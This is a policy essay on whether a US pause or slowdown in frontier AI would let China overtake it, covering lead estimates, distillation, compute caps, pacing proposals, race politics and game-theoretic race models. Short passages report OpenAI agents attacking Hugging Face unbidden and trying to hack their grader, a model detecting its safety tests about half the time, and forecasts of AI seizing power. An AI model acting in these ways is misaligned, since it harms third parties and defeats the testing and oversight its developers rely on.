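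Moonshot is also unusually exposed to export controls. Rented overseas computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to IFP figures in the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. At IFP's rate of a little over three months per doubling of compute, losing all the rented computing would set China back about six weeks, and losing the smuggled chips too would make that a little under three months. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Export controls may therefore slow some companies badly but the best-supplied ones much less, and China needs only one company to overtake the United States.

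#### Blocking distillation before a halt

Many people in Washington want to cut off distillation first, so that the United States would begin a halt with a longer lead. This would help with a short halt but could make a long one more dangerous. Suppose that the defences work completely and China falls 13 months behind. It would then advance at its old speed without American models, so an American halt would not slow it down. A rival that still relied on distillation would start only seven months behind but would fall to half speed during the halt. After six months, the United States would lead the independent rival by seven months and the dependent one by four. After 12 months, it would lead either rival by one month. After 24 months, it would be 11 months behind the independent rival and five months behind the dependent one.

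The advantage of blocking distillation thus disappears if the halt lasts more than a year. The gap would also take time to widen. If losing access to the outputs of American models cut Chinese progress to half speed, China would take a year to go from seven months behind to 13. A halt that began this winter would therefore come too early to benefit fully from the defences that American companies introduced in the autumn.

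### A full halt, a compute cap, a research limit and a release delay

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis examines how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI, drawing on proposals by the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought. It concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China, because slowing down would shrink its lead less than many people expect. The analysis covers limits on what developers use to build models, such as compute, and delays in releasing the results, but not a complete halt.

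The simplest way to enforce a full halt would be to make companies use all their compute to serve customers. AI Futures Project proposes this as a stopgap while the government prepares something better. The companies could keep earning money but could not train frontier models. Some progress would still continue, because engineers would find cheaper ways to run existing models, and companies might build up training data for use after the halt. If these activities gave US companies a quarter of their normal progress, and China kept its present speed, they would be two months behind China after a year, instead of the five months behind they would be with no progress.

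A compute cap would shorten the lead less than a halt would, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. At IFP's rate, halving the compute that American developers use for research would shorten their lead by about three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, so halving it would take between three and a half and seven months off the lead, and seven months is the whole lead.

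A severe cap would also endanger the lead far more than a mild one. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to use 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, so 5% of it is slightly less than the Chinese total. The group is describing a time when AI can do all of a company's software engineering, and it assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities somewhat. If American developers accepted such a cap today, they probably wouldn't stay ahead for long.

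Another of the group's proposals would instead restrict the use of AI in AI research, letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research should find this easier to accept, since they would expect the rule to change little. But most estimates put the American lead at nine months or less, so American researchers would have to work with AI assistants no better than the best Chinese models, and perhaps slightly worse. They would still have an advantage in chips.

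ChinaTalk argues that a release delay might preserve the lead. It supposes that Chinese developers gain about six months from distillation and other ways of following the leader. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. The true gap would stay roughly the same and might even widen.

The gap that customers see could still shrink. With a seven-month lead and a six-month delay, the American models on sale would be only a month ahead of the Chinese ones until Chinese progress slowed. Politicians might take this as proof that China was catching up and end the delay. A release delay also would not prevent theft or stop ideas from spreading by word of mouth. And if the new defences against distillation work as well as Anthropic says, Chinese developers learn little from released models,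 so withholding the models would slow them less.

### Amodei's case for pacing within the lead

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought powerful AI was so simple to build, given enough data and computing power, that no one could hold it back. If companies in democratic countries slowed down, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement.

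By September Amodei wanted to slow down, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

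He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He argued that researchers can learn a lot from current models, so they could now make good use of extra time.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, they would coordinate with authoritarian governments.

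In the second step, democracies can't slow down by more than their lead. Amodei wrote that if they do, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will "pull ahead", so he wants to keep the lead as large as possible. But he also hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and the lead is only six to nine months. If China kept its present speed, democracies would lose the lead well before they gained an extra year. The plan works only if China slows down too, whether because it has less to copy, has fewer chips or has agreed to.

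Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits on AI that improves AI and some control over the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. A single 90-day delay to all progress would use up less than half of a seven-month lead, but the losses would add up if every new generation of models were delayed that long.

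Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also prefers pacing to a pause. He thinks it would be a blunder to stop and later resume from a worse position, whereas pacing lets a government speed up or slow down depending on how well its institutions are coping. He admits that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, so its supporters can promise benefits it would not bring.

Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people told her on a trip to Washington that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that fear of China could become a permanent argument against slowing down, however large the lead gets. Lifland worries, by contrast, that no lead the United States is likely to have would be long enough.

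### If AI speeds up its own development

The worked example assumes steady progress. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, a lead in months would be a poor guide to a lead in ability. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who expects that once companies automate all their research, a jump like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will come at least every 24 hours. Such jumps used to take three to six months. At that speed, a lead of a few weeks could mean a larger gap in ability than the American lead does today.

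Hammond's forecast looks too aggressive. He also projected a straight line from the release dates of past models, which gave a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. American developers were far from that pace in early December. Yet even a modest acceleration would change the result of a halt. Suppose that China catches up in month seven and its research then doubles in speed because its models have become good enough to do much of the work. After a 12-month halt, China would be ten months ahead instead of 2.5.

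An American halt would therefore be riskiest just before AI could take over most AI research, if China was only a few months from the same point. But this is also when the AI Futures Project most wants the United States to slow down. Its members' median forecasts for AI that fully automates coding range from 2027 to 2030. In one illustration, getting from there to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take another year and a half at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI permanently takes power from humans. Using the lead to go more carefully would cut that risk to about 40%. These figures are the group's guesses, but they explain why it would use the lead late, when extra time is more useful because researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves and get their help with the research.

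If the United States wants to use its lead for a late slowdown, it has to keep that lead until then, which seems to argue against any slowdown now. The AI Futures Project is less sure, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state's spies. If the companies race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If they slow down and improve their security first, they could end up with a larger lead when it matters most.

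A slowdown could still leave AI research moving faster than it does today. According to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed it, envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the present one. If China kept its present speed, it would fall further behind during such a slowdown. To gain ground, it would have to speed up its own research too, with far fewer chips.

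IFP's policy would limit automated research only if the research passed a threshold of serious risk. Companies would then move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. The policy would not reduce the US lead before the threshold was passed, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a company had passed it.

### Restarting, unreleased models and lost customers

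The AI Futures Project suggests that if China were about to become dominant, the United States could speed up again. To do so in time, it would need good information about Chinese progress and a quick restart. A new frontier model takes months to train, so American models would not improve as soon as the halt ended. If the restart took three months, a 12-month halt would in effect last 15. With China advancing at half speed, the United States would end up two weeks behind instead of one month ahead.

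If the halt limited training but not construction, companies could keep installing chips and restart with more computing power than they had before. A moratorium on data centres would remove that advantage. Engineers might also leave during a long halt, and companies would have to replace them before returning to full speed.

Counting unreleased models, as ChinaTalk does, lengthens the US lead from seven months to nine. After a 12-month halt in which China advanced at half speed, the United States would still be three months ahead. But the Casar and Sanders bill would keep those models unreleased during the pause, so customers would have only older ones, which Chinese developers could overtake sooner.

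Those customers might switch to Chinese open-weight models. China's chip shortage wouldn't prevent this, because the customers could run the models on servers outside China. But most of the money would then go to the servers' owners, who might well be American. ChinaTalk likewise expects American developers to lose revenue without all of it going to Chinese ones. The loss would still matter for the lead, because American developers use their revenue to pay for research and chips. The damage would be small at first, while American models were still the best, and would grow once Chinese models caught up.

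### What the company pauses of 2026 can show

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried stopping part of their work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The company used the time to improve security and run more safety tests. It then released Astra, although Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the outside testers still could not tell whether it was safe, partly because the model detected the testing about half the time.

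Anthropic's delay to pre-training its next flagship model runs from November to January. A six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay and the 14-day wait. Investors evidently did not expect serious damage, although one morning's share price is very weak evidence of who will have the best models next year.

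The pauses show that a frontier company can survive stopping a major training run for a few weeks, but not how much of its lead a country would lose by stopping for a year. Each company stopped only some of its work, and its American competitors kept going, so Chinese developers still had new American models to learn from. Epoch's measure of the Chinese lag has also varied between four and 14 months since 2023, so the effect of a pause of a few weeks would be too small to detect.

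A national halt would also bind all American developers at once, so none could take business from another by carrying on, and they would have only foreign competition to worry about. Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week, and that since 2025 OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

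Anthropic's delay could provide better evidence once its next flagship model comes out and outsiders can compare it with the Chinese models of the time. Even then, it will be hard to separate the delay's effect from the effects of the November chip rule and the new defences against distillation, which began to slow Chinese developers in the same months.

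## How do Washington and Beijing reason about the race?

American officials mostly describe AI as a race that one country will win, although they disagree about what winning would mean. Chinese officials describe AI as a way to modernise the economy, but they also want China to lead the world in it and refuse to let Americans set its pace. Each government tends to see the other's precautions as threats, so even a sincere offer to slow down is hard to believe.

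### How the race entered American policy

The fear of losing to China dates from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Four years later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, responded to this fear by calling for more research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the people behind the chip controls that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea.

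ChatGPT came out a month after the controls. Three beliefs then spread among American policymakers: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Someone who believes all three will give up a great deal for a lead of a few months. The case for doing so is weaker if any one of them is wrong. For example, a country in second place could respond if AGI came gradually or if the first country's advantage were only temporary.

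President Trump, like Biden, treats AI as a race, but his administration defines winning differently. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1's release showed that Trump was right, because Biden had held American companies back without asking whether China would do the same. Several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For Sacks, the United States wins if the world runs on American chips and software. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by claiming that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. To achieve that dominance, the plan calls for removing regulations, building data centres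 faster and spreading American technology abroad.

How much harm a halt would do depends on what the two countries are racing for. If the first country to reach AGI wins everything, every month lost at the frontier is dangerous, but if they are competing for customers, a US halt in training does little damage until Chinese models catch up.

U.S. officials in 2026 sounded both confident and alarmed. In clips played on a June podcast from the think tank Brookings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States wanted to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country could not lose "the AI arms race". In September Bessent said that AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported that Trump telephoned Jensen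 Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and told him that the United States must beat China. Trump also called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax" and said that critics were playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to succeed, possibly including China.

Strong Chinese models and a comfortable American lead have both served as reasons to continue AI development. Sacks cited R1 in 2025, and later the Chinese models of summer 2026, as arguments against regulation. Bessent considers the American lead large and wants to protect it.

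### Companies and the race

Technology companies have used the fear of China to seek government funding and to argue against restrictions on their work. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, at a Senate hearing about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

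Companies used the argument to win contracts as well as to avoid rules. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

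This is good evidence that companies used the argument whenever it helped them. It doesn't show that the argument is false, or that the people making it were insincere. Companies with opposite interests also use the argument. Anthropic wants strict chip controls so that democracies stay ahead, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Knowing that there is a race is therefore not enough for a government to decide which policy to adopt.

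In the November 2026 interview *Chips, spies and a lame duck*, Kaiser Kuo, host of the *Sinica* podcast on China, says that Chinese analysts understand the American hawks' argument well and also see that attitudes to China tend to follow business models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and is hawkish, while Huang favoured both chip sales to China and the open-weight models that Chinese laboratories release.

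The counterargument is that the rivalry is real regardless of who profits from it. A speaker in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organisation, argues that American strategy turned towards China in Trump's first term because only China has the means to displace the United States as the world's most influential power. The Biden administration kept that view, and its 2022 National Security Strategy described China as America's most consequential competitor. American Affairs, a policy journal, argues that Americans misunderstand Chinese goals but still considers Beijing's desire for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute".

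The companies did not invent the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, but they probably did more to spread the narrower idea that both governments are racing towards AGI. The evidence for such a race is much weaker than the evidence for the rivalry.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. The dilemma is worst when other states cannot tell defensive steps from aggressive ones and when moving first seems to bring a large advantage. AI fits both conditions. Hospitals and armies can use the same chips, and some American executives say openly that whoever builds powerful AI first could dominate everyone else.

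With its 2022 chip controls, the Biden administration wanted to stop China from reaching powerful AI first. A scholar at the Harvard Kennedy School argues that the biggest side effect was an acute "sense of urgency" in China, where companies concluded that they had either lost or must build their own chips and software. An American official could easily see Beijing's later reluctance to let AI companies buy the H200 chip as preparation for a long contest. The official might then favor tighter controls, such as the November 2026 rule on rented chips, which give Chinese companies another reason to do without American suppliers.

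Faster American progress can have the same effect. At a discussion described by the think tank AEI, an analyst named Krejsa asked the panel to imagine being Xi Jinping and hearing American laboratories promise to transform the economy. He said he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable" in Xi's place. The panel largely left the question unanswered.

Talk of a race can itself do damage. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*. A Chinese participant pointed to its first line and said it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. If those people lose influence, Americans will have more reason to believe that China does not care about safety.

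Dario Amodei ran into this problem in September 2026, when he called for democracies to slow down within their lead and also for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. In response, a *Global Times* editorial called this a "silent AI Cold War" and accused him of trying to shut China out of global AI governance. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and confrontation would serve no one. Qi also quotes Li Yong, a trade researcher, who thinks AI companies use talk of danger as a face-saving excuse for not gaining an overwhelming lead from their huge investments. Americans who already doubted that China would slow down could take these responses as proof.

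An American halt without new controls would be a clearer sign of restraint, which is close to what Eli Lifland hopes for. But during the halt, the United States would lose some of the protection that controls provide. A government that wants both safety from China and China's trust has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

The security dilemma also assumes that both governments mainly want to be safe. If Beijing is determined to displace the United States whatever Washington does, American restraint will not persuade it to stop. Zhou Mi, another researcher Qi interviewed, says Americans always expect any country that gets ahead to push them down. He has a point, but Li and other analysts in the same article make much the same assumption about Americans.

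### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian thinks American reluctance to slow down has more to do with anxiety than with measurements. She calls the arguments behind it the "but China" bundle. Three concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its outputs (commercial success, the use of open-weight models, and adoption across the economy). Whenever tests show American models ahead, someone can answer that China is winning in one of these six areas. She thinks people often mistake a Chinese government target for an achievement, or a resource for the ability to use it.

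China's large electricity supply, for example, is of little use to AI developers without chips. Qian adds that China has less electricity per person, but this is a weaker point because a data centre needs spare power from its local grid, whatever the national average is.

She makes a similar argument about data. Pre-training took 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and one projection puts its share at only 7% by late 2026. A raw data advantage, even if China had one, would therefore matter less than it used to.

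#### Who is ahead in adoption?

It is harder to say which country leads in adopting AI. Former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd has said that China is many steps ahead in using AI in the real economy. A *Foreign Affairs* article, retold in Russian by Minval Politika, argues the opposite. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. When small Chinese hospitals tried to use DeepSeek's model, they lacked systems for collecting and processing the necessary data, and many clinics still keep patient records on paper.

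Surveys of individual users do not clearly show whether China or the United States leads in AI adoption. The newsletter China Innovation Watch reports that 602 million people in China, or 42.8% of the population, used generative AI in the second half of 2025. It compares this with 54.6% of working-age adults in the United States and concludes that China is behind. But the Chinese percentage includes children and the elderly. Only about two-thirds of Chinese people are of working age, so if most of the users are in that group, the two countries could be about level. The Wire China, a business magazine, says that various measures put China below other developed markets. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys contradict one another and that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in adoption.

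Chinese models are popular. Fortune (2026) reports that they had overtaken American models in weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. That figure reflects demand on one service, whose customers may live anywhere, and is little evidence of how Chinese businesses use AI. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that Chinese developers also accounted for 17.1% of model downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. This success matters if the race is for customers, but it doesn't mean that China is about to build the most capable model.

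#### The case that the margin is thin

Even if Qian is right about all six areas, the American lead could still be too short to last through a halt. A lead of six to nine months, counting unreleased models, is shorter than the halt many safety advocates want. It is also less time than many companies need to plan and build a data centre.

Suppose the United States halts for six months and needs another three to restart. If China keeps its present speed, the United States needs a lead of at least nine months to avoid falling behind. If China slows to half speed, four and a half months is enough. For a one-year halt, the figures are 15 months and seven and a half. The present lead would therefore cover a six-month halt if China slowed to half speed. At China's present speed, the lead would barely cover the halt, if at all, so it is reasonable to worry about falling behind.

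But this arithmetic also supports Qian's argument, because it shows that people who want a larger lead could put a number on it. They would have to say how long a slowdown they want and how fast they expect China to move during it. Without those estimates, they can keep asking for a larger lead indefinitely. The alarm also doesn't seem to fall when the lead grows. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column on the chip-smuggling scandal that brought down Nvidia's chief executive in November, argues that the evidence pointed to a widening American lead even before the scandal broke.

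Percentages add to the confusion, because a reader who sees only a small percentage will think the race is nearly tied. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Qi cites, put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, but that gap can take months of work to close.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Companies reason in a similar way. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

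The old promise depended on how dangerous the models were. The new condition also depends on what competitors are doing, so a company in a close race has the least obligation to stop. Yet close races are when developers are most tempted to cut corners. The best argument for the change is that a pause by a company only just ahead might achieve little if a less careful competitor took its place. But several companies could each follow the new rule and never pause, however worried they all were.

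Anthropic makes the same case for countries in an essay on AI leadership in 2028. It argues that democracies must lead in developing AI and that their main task is not to squander their advantage.

Anthropic did postpone pre-training its next flagship model later in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, says the company wanted time to protect its models from theft, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Altman said OpenAI had also slowed its internal work, "at a real competitive cost". A company can therefore accept some delay without a promise or a guaranteed lead, but both companies chose how long to wait and could change their minds.

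### What Beijing wants from AI

Chinese government plans show little sign of a state race to AGI. The term "AGI" does not appear in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, which is mainly about using AI across industry to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Its economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries used without there being a single winner.

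The Wire China reports that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national goal and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt it is imminent. In March 2025, Wang Zhongyuan, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said that AGI was at least five to ten years away, according to People's Daily's *Experts praise country's vision of AI development*. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so his estimate may have changed.

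*China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing recognises the dominant AI power may not be the one with the most powerful model, so it favours cheap, open-weight models that other countries will adopt. The government is taking central control over where data centres go, but Transformer finds no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

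Chinese companies have bigger ambitions. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies have far less money than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build it. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), thinks true AGI must be able to act in the physical world, so just building larger language models would not be enough.

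During an American halt, Chinese companies' aims would matter more than the wording of Beijing's plans. DeepSeek could overtake American models that had stopped improving without a national AGI programme, as long as it had enough chips and money and the government let it continue. Beijing could do so even if its own plans focused on applications.

The plans are also a poor guide to what Beijing would do if the situation changed. Officials wrote them while China was behind and short of chips, when it made sense to concentrate on applications. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says this strategy suits China's strengths in industry and specialised data. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes official language that ties AI to "comprehensive national power" and the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". If an American halt gave China a chance to take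 the lead, a government with those goals might well put more money into frontier AI.

### Would Beijing carry on, speed up or slow down?

Many Americans assume that China will never slow down. In the podcast Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, the host says that policy discussions, including ones with staff of frontier developers, often start from this assumption. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin disagrees. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he says one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries is the idea that China would carry on and win if America slowed down.

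Public statements from China mostly support the pessimists. On 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on the pace of AI, senior Chinese experts discussed the essays at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." He thought regulators should not hold back AI over one concern or another. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks the next day, and Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* summarizes them.

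Gao would, however, accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Those restrictions are narrower than a halt on frontier training, but they overlap with Amodei's worry about AI that improves itself. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He also wanted companies to be required to report incidents, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. Both men rejected a slowdown led by American executives, but not regulation itself.

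Other Chinese experts sound more worried. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, a longtime adviser to the Chinese government who moderated the discussion, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. In March 2024 he joined Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting in Beijing that drafted a statement on "red lines" for AI, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also took part. In January 2026 Xue again warned of the risks of advanced AI, starting with malicious misuse (China Daily, 2026). These experts have access to the government, but there is little sign that they have persuaded it to limit frontier training.

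Beijing is stricter about perceived threats to its own control. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that misuse of AI could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. According to *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian news report from Vesti.bg, Chinese leaders treat regulation at home and competition abroad as separate matters, and impose strict rules on their own companies without being ready to accept limits from outside.

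Chinese regulators have slowed the country's AI companies before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese developers delayed new models for three to six months in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and processed the first approvals. American competitors did not pause with them. Beijing accepted the delay because it wanted control over what chatbots could say about politics.

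The Trump administration did something similar in 2026. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could hack, the administration intervened in releases and even took the company's Claude Fable model offline. Dean Ball described the result as a licensing system in all but name. Both governments have thus held back their own companies, without waiting for the other, when they saw an immediate danger to themselves. But they interfered mainly with releases, and developers could keep training new models.

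If the United States halted AI research tomorrow, Beijing would most likely let its companies carry on. The shortage of chips would limit any attempt to speed up, at least at first. A slowdown seems plausible only if Chinese leaders come to fear frontier AI for their own reasons. A Chinese model that can hack as well as Mythos might give them such a reason. A co-founder of Zhipu has promised such a model before the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027. Sheehan thinks Chinese regulators are well prepared, because they already make developers run a battery of tests and submit the results before release. Most of those tests are about political content, and testing for cyberattacks would be new.

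## What do formal models of races say about stopping alone?

In most formal models of AI races, a country does badly if it stops alone while its rival races regardless. The country may do better if the rival would also prefer to stop, if the country leads by enough to slow down and still win, or if racing is extremely dangerous. The models cannot show which of these conditions hold, because the payoffs and risks are assumptions. They are useful mainly for working out what someone has to believe to favour stopping alone.

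### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two states each choose whether to halt or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome in two games, and higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other halts | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |
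| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. A state that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other halts, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although a joint halt would have given them 3 each.

In the assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma, each state wants to do whatever the other does. Let p be the probability that the other state halts:

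- Halting is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average.
- Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average.

Halting is better when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above one half. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a joint halt were worth 10 instead of 4, p would only have to be above one eighth.

If a rival is certain to race, halting is a mistake in both games, because it gives a payoff of 1 while racing gives 2. The games differ when one state halts first and the other can see it. Suppose the United States halts in a way that it cannot quickly reverse, and China then chooses whether to halt or race. In the assurance game, China gets 4 from halting and 3 from racing, so it halts too. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 3 from halting and 4 from racing, so it races. Eli Lifland's hope that an American halt would help persuade China fits the assurance game, while Speaker Johnson's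 warning fits the prisoner's dilemma.

The dispute is therefore partly about which game the two countries are playing, which depends on whether a state would rather race alone than have both sides stop. A 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has the prisoner's dilemma in its title, while other scholars argue for the trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAND model as a bridge between the two views, because it includes what states believe about the costs and timing of AGI and what they earn along the way.

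The two governments may also see the game differently, and fear of AI in only one of them would not be enough to prevent a race. If the United States had the payoffs of the assurance game and China those of the prisoner's dilemma, China would race, and the United States would do best to race as well.

### Trading safety for speed

A developer can also keep going but take more care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that most later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the race works like this:

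1. Each team has a level of capability, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.

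A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. But with n teams, it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut adds risk without any benefit. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

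Teams thus take fewer precautions when they are more hostile or more numerous. They take more precautions when µ is high, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of a disaster in a race with µ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, hostility 1 | 2 teams, hostility 0.5 | 5 teams, hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
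| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when the race is close. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead divided by the level of hostility between teams. With hostility at 1, a team that leads by 0.1 takes a tenth of the possible precautions. If it took more, the runner-up could overtake it by neglecting safety. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot react this way. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

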